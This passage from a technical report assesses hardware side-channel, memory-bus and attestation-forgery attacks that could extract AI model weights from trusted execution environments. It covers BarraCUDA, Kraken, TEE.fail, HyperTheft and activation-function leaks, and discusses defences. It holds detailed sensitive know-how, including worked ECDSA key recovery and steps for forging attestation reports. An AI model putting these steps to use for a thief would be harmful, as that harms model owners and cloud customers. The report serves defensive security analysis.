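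*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) considers 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 candidates for each weight. The running sum lets an attacker test weights separately, so nine weights take about 315,000 guesses instead of the 35,000<sup>9</sup> needed to guess all nine at once from their final sum.

The attacker has to extract the weights in order, because testing the second weight requires the sum that the first one produced, and testing the second layer requires the first layer's outputs. The attacker calculates these from the weights already extracted, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. With AES, by contrast, an attacker can test each key byte in the first round independently.

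An attacker can reuse one set of power traces to analyse every weight in the model, because a fast enough probe captures the leakage from all of them in a single recording of an inference. The attacker also has to know the inputs. A TEE hides other users' inputs from the host's operator, but the operator can open an account and send their own.

### What physical probes have recovered

BarraCUDA targeted two small Nvidia computers for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Horvath and colleagues removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed an electromagnetic probe between capacitors near the chip. The probe picks up the field created by changes in current, so it detects the same kind of leakage as a power measurement. BarraCUDA sampled the signal ten billion times per second, ten million times the rate of DeepTheft.

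The researchers first practised on a device whose weights they could set, to find out when each weight leaked. They then extracted weights from the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. Some weights needed many more traces than others, but 20 million traces were always enough. Collecting and aligning the traces took 11 to 12 days on the Jetson Nano, which computed with 16-bit floating-point weights, and two days on the Orin Nano, which used 8-bit integers. After that, each weight took five or six minutes to compute.

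Recovering a trillion weights at six minutes each would take one GPU about 11 million years, and ten thousand GPUs more than a thousand years. Faster software would reduce that time, but the experiment also left out much of the difficulty. The network had random weights instead of trained ones, and the researchers did not carry errors from one weight to the next. BarraCUDA showed that individual weights leak from a GPU despite the other work it does at the same time. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

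*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) moved on to Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix multiplication on modern Nvidia GPUs. These units perform so many multiplications at once that a single multiplication is hard to detect, but many of the multiplications use the same weight with different inputs. The researchers therefore predicted the total number of bit changes across sixteen results that shared a weight, and looked for that total in the measurements.

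Researchers held a probe over a Jetson Orin Nano's chip, using infrared photographs taken through the silicon to find the right spot. They recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Their paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, but both are far below the millions that BarraCUDA needed. In one example, combining measurements from three moments when the GPU used the same weight reduced the number to about 10,000.

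This attack needed carefully chosen inputs because each result depended on four weights. To isolate one weight, the researchers set the inputs for the other three to zero. An attacker can do that with the pixels of an image, but not with text sent to a language model, because the model converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication.

Horvath and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. They recorded the card's radio emissions from a metre away, through a pane of glass, using an antenna and a software-defined radio. They tried to recover three individual weights, assuming they already knew the seven weights before each one. With two million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

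Without knowing the preceding seven weights, the attacker would also have to guess their combined contribution, which raises the number of combinations from 5,106 to about 22 trillion per weight. That contribution would have to stay constant while the input to the targeted weight changed, and the attacker can't arrange this with ordinary prompts. The researchers don't consider the attack practical yet. They suggest that open models adapted with LoRA would be a smaller target. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, so a thief can download the open model and needs to steal only the additions.

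The attack that needed the fewest traces targeted a much simpler device. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) used a ChipWhisperer-Lite, a small board made for power analysis, to measure the power of a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz. In the paper's template attack, the attacker first records the power of a device running known weights to learn what to expect for each Hamming weight, then finds the candidate whose expected power best fits later measurements.

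This preparation used 50,000 traces from 500 random networks. The attack then recovered an unknown 32-bit weight exactly in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in all 100 with 263 or more. The wrong candidates that were hardest to rule out were a half, a quarter or a sixteenth of the true weight, because dividing a floating-point number by a power of two changes its exponent but not its fraction bits.

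The attack recovered a single weight, the first of 67 in a toy network. That weight is the easiest to recover because the attacker directly chooses the number it multiplies. The chip also calculated each floating-point product in software, through a series of integer instructions, so the weight could leak at several points. The researchers prepared and carried out the attack on the same board, so they did not have to deal with differences between chips.

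| Experiment | Target | Equipment and access | Traces | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Probe beside the chip, heatsink removed | Up to 20 million | Weights from the first two layers of a randomly initialised network |
| Kraken, near field | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the exposed chip, chosen inputs | 100,000–300,000 on average | All 288 in the first of two layers |
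| Kraken, far field | RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B | Antenna one metre away, behind glass | 2 million | One of three tested, with the preceding seven assumed known |
| Guess My Weight | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | Power measurement board, chosen inputs | 171–263, after 50,000 for preparation | 1 of 67 |

All of these experiments needed an instrument near the chip, so they fit an attacker such as a data centre technician better than a hostile hypervisor. A host with only software access might use zero-stepping to hold an SGX enclave at one multiplication while the host reads the power meter. When Lipp and colleagues did this to a program modelled on RSA, recovering each key bit took about half a second. At that rate, a small network with 550,000 weights of 16 bits each would take around seven weeks, and a trillion one-byte weights would take over 120,000 years. These estimates are optimistic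 for the attacker, because the RSA attack only had to distinguish two possible operands.

### Extraction without any noise

To test whether a better probe would solve the attacker's problem, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfect one in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. Their simulated attacker saw exactly how many bits changed at every step of the running sum, with no noise or uncertainty about timing. It had to extract trained networks one layer at a time, using its own earlier results, including any mistakes.

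Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal a complete AES key. Neural networks needed far more, even for an approximate copy.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for an approximate copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple image network | 8 | About 550,000 | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | About 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

An approximate copy here means one that classifies test images as accurately as the original, with an accuracy of 84.45% for the simple network and 92.78% for VGG-11. The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer. That single attempt took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which Qaiss and colleagues price at over $5,000.

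Although 5,000 traces were enough to match the eight-layer network's accuracy, 150,000 did not recover every weight. The number of traces needed also depends on what the attacker can measure. Matching the accuracy took 20,000 traces when the simulated probe showed the number of ones in each sum instead of the number of bits that changed.

The number of traces an attack needs seems to depend much more on a network's depth than on its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers and needs at least ten times as many traces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with depth. It quadrupled from 8 to 11 layers. At that rate, a 21-layer network would need about two million traces, which is consistent with the attack's failure on ResNet-18 with 200,000. A 96-layer network, the depth of GPT-3, would need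 around 10<sup>21</sup>. These estimates can't be taken literally because they extrapolate from two successes and one failure, but they give little reason to expect that an attack on ResNet-18 could be scaled up to a large language model.

### Rounding collisions

This is difficult partly because different weights can produce identical running sums. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues studied, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0005 apart just above 0.5, but about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16.

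Suppose the running sum is 8, the next input is 0.5, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or the next representable number, 0.50049.

- A weight of 0.5 gives a product of 0.25 and a sum of 8.25.
- A weight of 0.50049 gives a product of 0.25024 and a sum of 8.25024, which the processor rounds to 8.25.

Both weights change the same bits, so even a perfect probe can't distinguish them on this input. 49 different weights between about 0.492 and 0.508 all give the same sum, 8.25. If the running sum had been 0, the processor would have stored 0.25 and 0.25024 as different numbers. The attacker needs an input for which rounding doesn't erase the difference, and for some weights such inputs are rare.

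Running sums tend to grow as a layer adds more products, so collisions become more common towards the end of a sum. For the first weight in a kernel, the true value and the closest wrong candidate collided on about a quarter of inputs. This rose to about half for the second weight and nearly all for the last weights in the longest sums. AES differs greatly because changing one bit of the key scrambles the result.

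The same rounding lets approximate copies of a model work. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running sums returned to their original values within a few steps. Many networks also set negative results to zero, which removes an error if both the correct and the incorrect result are negative. A thief has trouble finding the last digits of a weight largely because those digits hardly affect what the model does.

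### Less varied data in deeper layers

Correlation analysis needs inputs that vary. If a weight always multiplies the same number, its contribution to the power consumption is constant, so correlation can't reveal the weight. Encryption keeps data looking random at every step, but an image classifier gradually discards detail until it has reduced thousands of pixels to one of ten labels. Its deeper layers therefore receive fewer distinct values, many of them zero.

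The attack worked much better with photographs as input than with random pixels in almost every layer, probably because a trained network responds to photographs in more varied ways. Randomly chosen weights, which BarraCUDA had used, were a poor substitute for trained ones. In the eight-layer network, they made the values in deeper layers either overflow the 16-bit format or shrink towards zero, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on.

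Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker can recover more of a convolutional layer's weights by choosing which position in the image to target for each one. The layer applies the same weight at many positions, so the attacker can pick the one where the inputs vary most. With 40,000 traces, extraction of VGG-11 failed when the attacker always used the same position, but the extracted model matched the original's accuracy when the attacker chose the best position for each weight. Some weights in the later layers remained wrong because their input was always zero, but those weights never affect the output.

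### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues chose a realistic noise level by simulating the BarraCUDA experiment and adjusting the noise until their results matched. The noise had a standard deviation of 850 bits, while a 16-bit sum can change by at most 16 bits. With 12.24 million traces, random weights and no errors carried forward, the simulated attack correctly recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second.

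The next test used a trained EfficientNet, realistic inputs and an attacker whose earlier errors carried forward. With the same number of traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's 864 weights bit for bit, and 1.74% of the second layer's. It did only slightly better on the eight-layer network, recovering 38.3% of the first layer's weights. With about two-thirds of the first layer wrong, the attack has no sound basis for recovering later layers.

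A rough calculation helps explain this. If each of the 16 bits flipped at random, the number of flips would typically vary by about 2. With noise of 850, the correct weight's predictions would correlate with the measurements at about 0.0024. Lipp and colleagues' formula gives a noise level of 0.0011 for 12.24 million traces. The attacker can therefore rule out a completely wrong weight, but not a wrong weight whose predictions nearly match the correct one's, and rounding creates many of these.

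Even much less noise would be a problem. Making a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces when the noise had a standard deviation of 4 bits, and about 400,000 at 8 bits. At 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough. Kraken's improved method probably helps, but not enough. If it cut the number of traces 200-fold, from 20 million to 100,000, that would be like dividing the noise by about 14, which would still leave a standard deviation of around 60 bits.

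### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulation covers one family of attacks, in which the attacker tests weights in order against the running sum. It assumes a perfect probe, which favors the attacker, but stronger attacks are conceivable. The simulated attack uses one measurement per weight from each trace, whereas Kraken combined several. Qaiss and colleagues also mention work by Coqueret and colleagues, who used an electromagnetic probe to see which neurons were active and calculated the weights from that. Results about running sums don't set a limit on attacks of that kind.

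The number format may matter even more. The simulation stores running sums in 16 bits, but the GPU running Llama in the Kraken experiment multiplied 16-bit numbers and kept the sum in 32 bits. In the worked example, a 32-bit sum would have kept 8.25 and 8.25024 distinct. Integer arithmetic avoids rounding collisions. The Orin Nano adds the products of 8-bit numbers exactly in a 32-bit integer sum, and each weight has only 256 possible values. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer models and acknowledge that these might be easier to attack. Developers often convert models to 8 or even 4 bits to make them cheaper to run, so a good share of real deployments use formats that were not tested. Integers would not restore the variety of data in deep layers, though, or reduce the measurement noise.

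All the simulated targets were also small image networks. Language models are much deeper and wider, which should make extraction harder. But their layers are structured differently and may not lose variety in the same way.

An incomplete extraction can still be useful to an attacker. The attacker can tell where extraction starts to fail, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers recovered up to that point and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they kept, the fewer labelled images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Keeping more layers also made it easier to construct adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the original model misclassifies. This is less of a concern for the developer of a large model, since the first few layers are a small part of what they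 paid to train. It is a greater concern for a company that ships a small vision model inside a camera, because the customer can attach a probe and record as many traces as they like.

### Masking and shuffling

The owner of a cryptographic key can replace it before an attacker has collected enough power traces to recover it, but replacing a model's weights requires retraining. Masking has a similar effect to replacing the weights because it changes how the processor represents them each time it uses them.

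Suppose a model uses 8-bit integers, which wrap around to 0 after 255. The program can split a weight of 5 into two random-looking shares, 200 and 61, because they add up to 261, which wraps around to 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the processor multiplies each share separately and gets 88 and 183 after wrapping. These add up to 271, which wraps around to 15, the correct answer. For the next request, the program picks a new pair of shares.

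Masking with two shares requires at least twice as many multiplications, twice as much memory for the weights and a constant supply of random numbers. Doubling the memory particularly slows large language models, which often spend more time fetching weights than multiplying them. Setting negative results to zero takes many extra operations, because the sign of the real sum can't be determined from either share alone. Masking also works badly with floating-point numbers, since large random shares would round away the digits of a small weight. An attacker can still get around masking by combining measurements of both shares, although this takes many more traces. Adding a third share makes this attack harder but requires even more computation, memory and random numbers.

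Shuffling adds less overhead. The processor performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight produced which part of the trace. If it shuffles the nine weights of a 3 × 3 kernel, each weight is in its expected place in only one trace out of nine. The correlation falls to a ninth, and the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. Adding up the measurements from all nine places can reduce that to about nine times as many. The number of multiplications stays the same, but the program has to generate a new order for each run and fetch data out of sequence. GPUs are fast because they process large, regular blocks, and Tensor Cores fix the order within each block, so a program can shuffle only whole blocks if it is to keep most of that speed.

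In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues expect masking or shuffling to hinder a nearby probe significantly, but they did not test either method or measure its overhead. They consider metal shielding sufficient against an antenna a metre away, and shielding doesn't slow the model down. None of these measures would do much against DeepTheft. A masked or shuffled layer still takes a characteristic time and amount of energy. To hide the architecture, a developer would have to add dummy work until different layers looked alike.

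## Reaching the weights through keys, attestation and memory traffic

A trillion weights of 16 bits each contain 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, while the key that decrypts them may contain only 256. The key is over 60 billion times shorter, so slow side channels seem to threaten weights mainly through keys. That argument has four premises:

1. Anyone with the key and the encrypted file can recover every weight exactly.
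2. The processor uses the key often enough for an attacker to measure it.
3. The key passes through hardware that the attacker can measure.
4. The attacker can also get the encrypted file.

Encryption that works correctly makes the first premise true. The other three depend on how the owner deploys the model.

### Is the key used often enough?

The loader needs the file's key only when the model starts. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, so an attack like PLATYPUS would need to restart the model about 270 times, and the file's varied content would probably obscure the power signal. A hostile host could try to avoid that problem by substituting a file that repeats one block, but a loader that checks the file's authenticity before decrypting it would reject the substitute.

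The key service receives every request, so the owner can make measurement harder still by having the service stop releasing the key after a few unexplained restarts. The owner can also split the file into 1,000 pieces, each with its own key. Each key then decrypts two gigabytes per start, enough for about eight traces of the size PLATYPUS used.

The loader's temporary private key may be easier to steal, even though the loader uses it only once. A hostile operating system can hold an enclave at a single instruction, and PLATYPUS recovered an RSA key this way from one run of a vulnerable library. With the loader's key, the host could decrypt the message that contains the file's key. If separate session keys also encrypt the connection, the host would have to recover those too.

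### Can separate hardware hold the key?

A dedicated circuit could hold the file's key, decrypt the weights and write them straight into protected memory. The main cores would never handle the key, so measuring their power draw would not reveal it. The circuit's own power draw could still leak the key, and its firmware would become part of the trusted computing base.

AMD keeps its attestation keys in a separate security processor, an Arm core on the same chip as the main cores. The processor derives these keys by repeatedly hashing a secret root seed, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. An attacker who breaks into old firmware can keep hashing to get the keys for even older versions, but can't get the keys for newer ones because reversing the hash is infeasible. An attacker who gets the root seed can derive the keys for every version.

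In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to support SEV-SNP. They loaded their own code onto the security processor through a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. The chip blocked software from reading the fuses that protect its secrets but did not properly block writes to them, which allowed Shen and Qin to recover the seed.

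The attack doesn't require physical access, but it does require control of the host's software and of the firmware in the server's flash memory, which an attacker can rewrite through the board management controller. Shen and Qin reported the firmware exploit to AMD in January 2026 and the fuse attack in April. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness. On Milan, the attack shows that moving a key away from the main cores can leave it exposed to the host even if the move protects it from the cores' power meter.

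### Can the thief get the encrypted file?

A hostile provider usually has the encrypted file on its own disks. An intruder in the host can copy it, but has to move two terabytes out of the data centre without anyone noticing, which takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Another customer on the same server normally can't reach the file, so a stolen key would be useless to them.

The owner could instead store the file elsewhere and send it encrypted with a fresh key each time the model starts. The host would still carry the encrypted data and could record it, but the thief would need that session's key to decrypt the recording.

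Some systems avoid putting the whole model in a TEE by running most of the calculation on faster, unprotected hardware and hiding the data with random-looking noise. The confidentiality of the weights can then depend on another small secret. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that reusing a fixed, precomputed secret to save time makes such a system vulnerable.

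### What a stolen attestation key does

An attacker who steals a decryption key can decrypt the files encrypted with it. Stealing an attestation key lets the attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE, so that the model's owner sends it the decryption key or the weights.

Suppose a key service releases the file's key only to an approved loader. Anyone with a copy of the loader can hash it to get its measurements. The thief writes a report containing those measurements, the service's fresh challenge and a public key whose private half the thief holds, then signs the report with the stolen attestation key. The report passes every check, so the service encrypts the file's key for the thief.

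Replacing the file's key doesn't solve this problem, because the service would send the new key to the thief too. The manufacturer has to revoke the stolen key's certificate, or the owner has to stop accepting it, and neither will happen until someone notices the theft.

The stolen key doesn't have to come from the machine the owner rented. If the service accepts any genuine processor of an approved model, a thief can buy a server with one and extract its attestation key at home. An accomplice who has broken into the provider's host can then use that key to answer the service's challenge. The provider's physical security doesn't prevent this, because nobody needs physical access to the provider's hardware.

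### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that computer hobbyists could steal attestation keys from current server processors for under $1,000. The researchers used second-hand parts to build an interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in recent servers, and connected it to an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

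The attack exploits deterministic memory encryption. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the memory bus both times. The attacker can't decrypt it, but can tell that the data is the same. Intel's original SGX didn't have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that the switch to deterministic encryption allowed server processors to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

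To save time, a program that signs with ECDSA first fills a small table with precomputed values. It then processes the signature's temporary secret number a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose an entry. With two bits at a time, the table has four entries. As the program fills the table, the attacker records the entries' ciphertexts, A, B, C and D, for the bits 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the attacker later sees the program use C, B and D, the attacker knows that the secret number contains 10, 01 and 11.

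Knowing the temporary number is enough to calculate the permanent signing key. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

s = (h + r × d) / k

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* the permanent key and *k* the temporary number. All the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number. Once the attacker has *k*, the only unknown left is *d*:

d = (s × k − h) / r

As a toy example, suppose the numbers wrap around at 11, with h = 4, r = 5, k = 3 and s = 2. Then the permanent key d is (2 × 3 − 4) / 5 = 2 / 5. Because 5 × 7 = 35, which wraps around to 2, d = 7. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

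The interposer monitored only one of the sixteen memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system to put the target data on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its cache, and controlled the enclave's execution so that they knew when to record. An attacker therefore needs control of the operating system as well as access to the memory bus. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation system rated it as trusted.

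The extracted key came from an Intel enclave that both SGX and TDX rely on for attestation. An attacker with this key can sign reports for either technology from a machine with no TEE. Intel uses a separate signing key for each machine, but this does little to protect a relying party that doesn't check which machine signed a report.

Researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, which support ciphertext hiding. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from doing so.

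Bus attacks of this kind work much better against keys than against weights. AES encrypts memory in 128-bit blocks, each of which holds eight 16-bit weights. To identify a block's contents from its ciphertext, an attacker might need a dictionary of up to 2<sup>128</sup> entries for each address. The table in the signing program is easy to exploit because it has only a few entries and the attacker sees the program create them all.

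### Related attacks on the memory bus

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded the addresses that an SGX processor requested rather than the encrypted data. These addresses travel over the bus unencrypted, and their pattern leaked confidential data from a spell checker and a database. Randomised encryption, which would stop TEE.fail's dictionary, would not hide the addresses.

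Shortly before TEE.fail, two interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted Intel's server version of SGX on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap built a dictionary of ciphertexts, much as TEE.fail did. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap took under 45 minutes to get a key that could forge SGX reports. Battering RAM made two addresses refer to the same memory, which let the attacker read and change an enclave's data. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that this memory encryption also lacks a check to detect replayed data.

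### Consequences for NVIDIA's confidential computing

A server that runs a model on a protected GPU has to produce two reports, one for the confidential virtual machine and one for the GPU. Asad and Grunseid explain how the owner checks both before trusting the system. Intel's documentation for its attestation service describes the evidence for the two parts as independent.

Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's attestation report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer, so they did not have to break the GPU's own protections. The owner relies on software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to it, but a thief who can forge the virtual machine's report can run any software there.

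The researchers tried this on two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The researchers did not steal a proprietary model in the experiment, but an owner who released weights based on the same two reports would be sending them to a machine whose operator could read its memory.

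### The vendors' reply and the available defences

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's notice, published in October 2025, listed no revisions as of April 2026.

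Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption circuit, so existing Intel processors will probably remain vulnerable. Intel says that an integrity mode on recent Xeon processors gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, which reads traffic on the memory bus without changing any data.

Some research on protecting models makes the same exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design that uses attestation to prove properties of large generative models, treats bus interposers and physically swapped GPUs as out of scope.

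For now, the most useful defence is for the owner to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. The key service can keep a list of individual processors known to be in secure buildings and refuse all others, so a key taken from a thief's own server is useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting such lists or checking machines' locations. Intel also lets platform owners show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold.

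These checks don't stop a data centre technician from attaching an interposer to a processor on the list. The developer has to trust the provider to prevent that, so the defence works for a developer who trusts the provider's physical security but not its software, and offers little protection to one who doesn't trust the provider at all.

### HyperTheft: building a substitute from encrypted memory

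Deterministic encryption can leak information about a model's weights without exposing any keys. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploits the fact that a neural network repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same addresses. If the ciphertext at an address doesn't change between two writes, both results were the same. For example, many networks set negative results to zero, so two negative results in a row could produce the same ciphertext, and whether a result is negative depends on the weights.

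The attacker records these matches during one run of the model. The record doesn't reveal the individual weights, because the program loaded them into memory beforehand and the matches involve only some of the intermediate results. HyperTheft instead feeds the record to another neural network, which generates weights for a substitute model that does the same task. The attacker trains this generator in advance on their own models, with data of the same general type, such as chest X-rays.

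The attacker doesn't need to know the victim model's architecture or send inputs to the model. One run is enough for a task with two possible answers. For a task with more, the method builds a separate two-way classifier for each answer and needs one run for each. Yuan and colleagues generated over 8,000 sets of weights for networks including ResNet and Transformer models, with test accuracies between 77% and 97%.

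The method recovered effectively none of the exact weights, since it doesn't try to. Its accuracy figures need to be compared with random guessing, which scores about 50% on a balanced two-way task. The study focuses on analysing the records and relies on existing tools to collect them.

Yuan and colleagues argue that exact extraction is impractical partly because as few as one to five wrong weights out of ten million can ruin a network. That figure comes from attacks that deliberately flip bits in the most important weights. The errors in an approximate copy are mostly tiny and in weights that have little effect, so the figure does not contradict Qaiss and colleagues' finding that approximate copies work well.

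HyperTheft probably could not copy a large language model. Each comparison of two writes has a yes-or-no result, so a record of ten million comparisons contains at most ten million bits. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains over a million times as much. The generator has to supply the rest using what it learned from the attacker's own models. That may be enough to distinguish two kinds of image, but not to reproduce abilities that took a huge training run to develop.

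AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, which is the easiest way to collect the data. An attacker on the memory bus can still collect it. Encryption that produced a different ciphertext for every write would stop both methods, but designers of server processors gave up that property to protect more memory.

### Recovering weights from activation functions

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from an SGX enclave using only software. They targeted activation functions, which a network applies to each neuron's sum of weighted inputs. Many of these call the exponential function, and common implementations of it take a shortcut when the input is very large or very small. In Intel's version for SGX, any input above about 88.72 causes an overflow, so the function stops early, after 17 instructions.

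A hostile operating system can single-step the enclave and see which four-kilobyte page of memory each instruction uses. The attacker can therefore count instructions to tell whether the function took the shortcut. The attacker can then try larger and smaller inputs to find the exact input at which the function starts taking it.

Suppose a neuron has one input, a secret weight *w* and a secret bias *b*, a constant that it adds to the sum. The attacker finds that the overflow shortcut starts at an input of 173.44, and that a similar shortcut, for sums below about −103.97, starts at −211.94:

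173.44 × w + b = 88.72

−211.94 × w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.38 × w = 192.69, so the weight is 0.5. Putting that into either equation gives a bias of 2. A neuron with eleven inputs has twelve unknowns and needs at least twelve equations.

The main experiment used a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs and has 100 neurons in its first layer. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 parameters of that layer (1,100 weights and 100 biases). The layers they describe have 2,221 parameters in total, so this was about 54% of the model.

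With 20 queries per parameter (24,000 in total, plus a short calibration), the average error was 0.008, but the largest was 4.5, enough to make that parameter useless. With 55 queries per parameter, the largest error fell to 0.15. The researchers suspect that rounding in the calculations caused the large errors, and found that extra equations reduced them.

A second network, which multiplied two numbers, used the more common sigmoid function. The attack recovered all 12 parameters in the first layer, about 20% of the network's 61. It got some information about the next layer but could not determine the signs needed to solve for the weights. Sigmoid produces only values between 0 and 1, so an attacker often can't make the next layer's sums large enough to reach a shortcut.

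The attacker must be able to send the model arbitrary numbers, including very large ones. A program that limits its inputs to a normal range makes this harder, and a language model accepts text rather than arbitrary numbers. Even without these obstacles, making 20 queries for each of a trillion parameters would take over 600 years at a thousand queries per second.

Programmers can prevent the leak by making activation functions run the same instructions and access memory in the same pattern for every input. Some libraries already do this by accident, because vector instructions run faster without branches. In the survey by Spielman and colleagues, TensorFlow's standard CPU version had no leak in the four functions they checked, but PyTorch's sigmoid did. PyTorch's softmax, which language models use heavily, was safe only on processors with certain vector instructions. In an SGX enclave, a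 hostile host could falsely report that the processor lacked these instructions, making PyTorch use the leaky version.

The researchers also suggest limiting the number of queries as a supplement to secure code. Their method should also work on confidential virtual machines, since others have shown how to single-step both AMD SEV and Intel TDX. It doesn't directly apply when a GPU computes the activation functions, because the CPU's memory accesses no longer show which shortcut the calculation took.

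### Comparing the routes

| Attack | Access needed | What it recovered | Model size shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATYPUS | Software on the host | AES and RSA keys | No model involved |
| Kraken, near field | Probe over the chip, chosen inputs | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | Two small layers |
| Kraken, far field | Antenna one metre away | One of three weights tested, with the preceding seven assumed known | About 1 billion weights |
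| TEE.fail | Memory bus and operating system of one machine | Attestation key | Any size |
| Attack on EPYC Milan | Host software and firmware | Root seed for attestation keys | Any size |
| HyperTheft | Encrypted memory, through software or the bus | Substitute models, but no exact weights | ResNet and Transformer classifiers |
| Activation functions | Host software, chosen inputs | 1,200 of 2,221 parameters | 2,221 parameters |

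A forged attestation report should work for a model of any size, because the owner's own systems deliver the whole file once they accept the report. This is an inference from how attestation works, since neither experiment stole a large model.

The developer of a very large model benefits most from a strict key service that accepts only listed processors with current firmware. On EPYC Milan, someone with the root seed can forge a report for any firmware version, so checking the reported version is not enough. A company that runs a small model on ordinary processors also needs activation functions that don't leak, since an attacker could extract a useful share of its weights without stealing any key.

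## Trusted execution on GPUs and other AI accelerators

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so a TEE that covers only the CPU leaves the weights exposed during inference. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) traces earlier attempts to extend TEEs to GPUs. Graviton (2018) redesigned the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could only emulate the new hardware. HIX (2019) changed the connection between the CPU and the GPU, but did not protect against physical attacks on that connection or on GPU memory. NVIDIA could change its own chips, and it introduced the first commercial GPU TEE in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The next generation, Blackwell, also has one, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the newer Rubin platform as well.

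### How the weights reach the GPU

NVIDIA's design pairs the GPU with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP processor. The virtual machine runs the GPU's driver and has exclusive use of the whole GPU. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU and virtual machine work together, and Gu and colleagues add details from their own tests on an H100.

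1. The GPU starts up and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a connection that others can read. They derive their encryption keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys, with separate ones for different directions and types of traffic.
3. The GPU closes its protected memory and most of its registers to the host. Registers are small storage cells through which software controls the GPU and checks its state.
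4. The virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report, which contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings. It compares them with NVIDIA's reference values and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the GPU's certificates.
5. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the host can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into its protected memory.

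When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU erases its memory and keys.

The encryption in step 5 combines the key with a counter that changes for every message. If the virtual machine sends the same block of weights twice, the host sees two different ciphertexts, so it can't build the kind of dictionary that TEE.fail built for CPU memory. But the weights pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU, so they still depend on the CPU's protection. TEE.fail also showed that a forged CPU report alongside a genuine GPU report can pass attestation.

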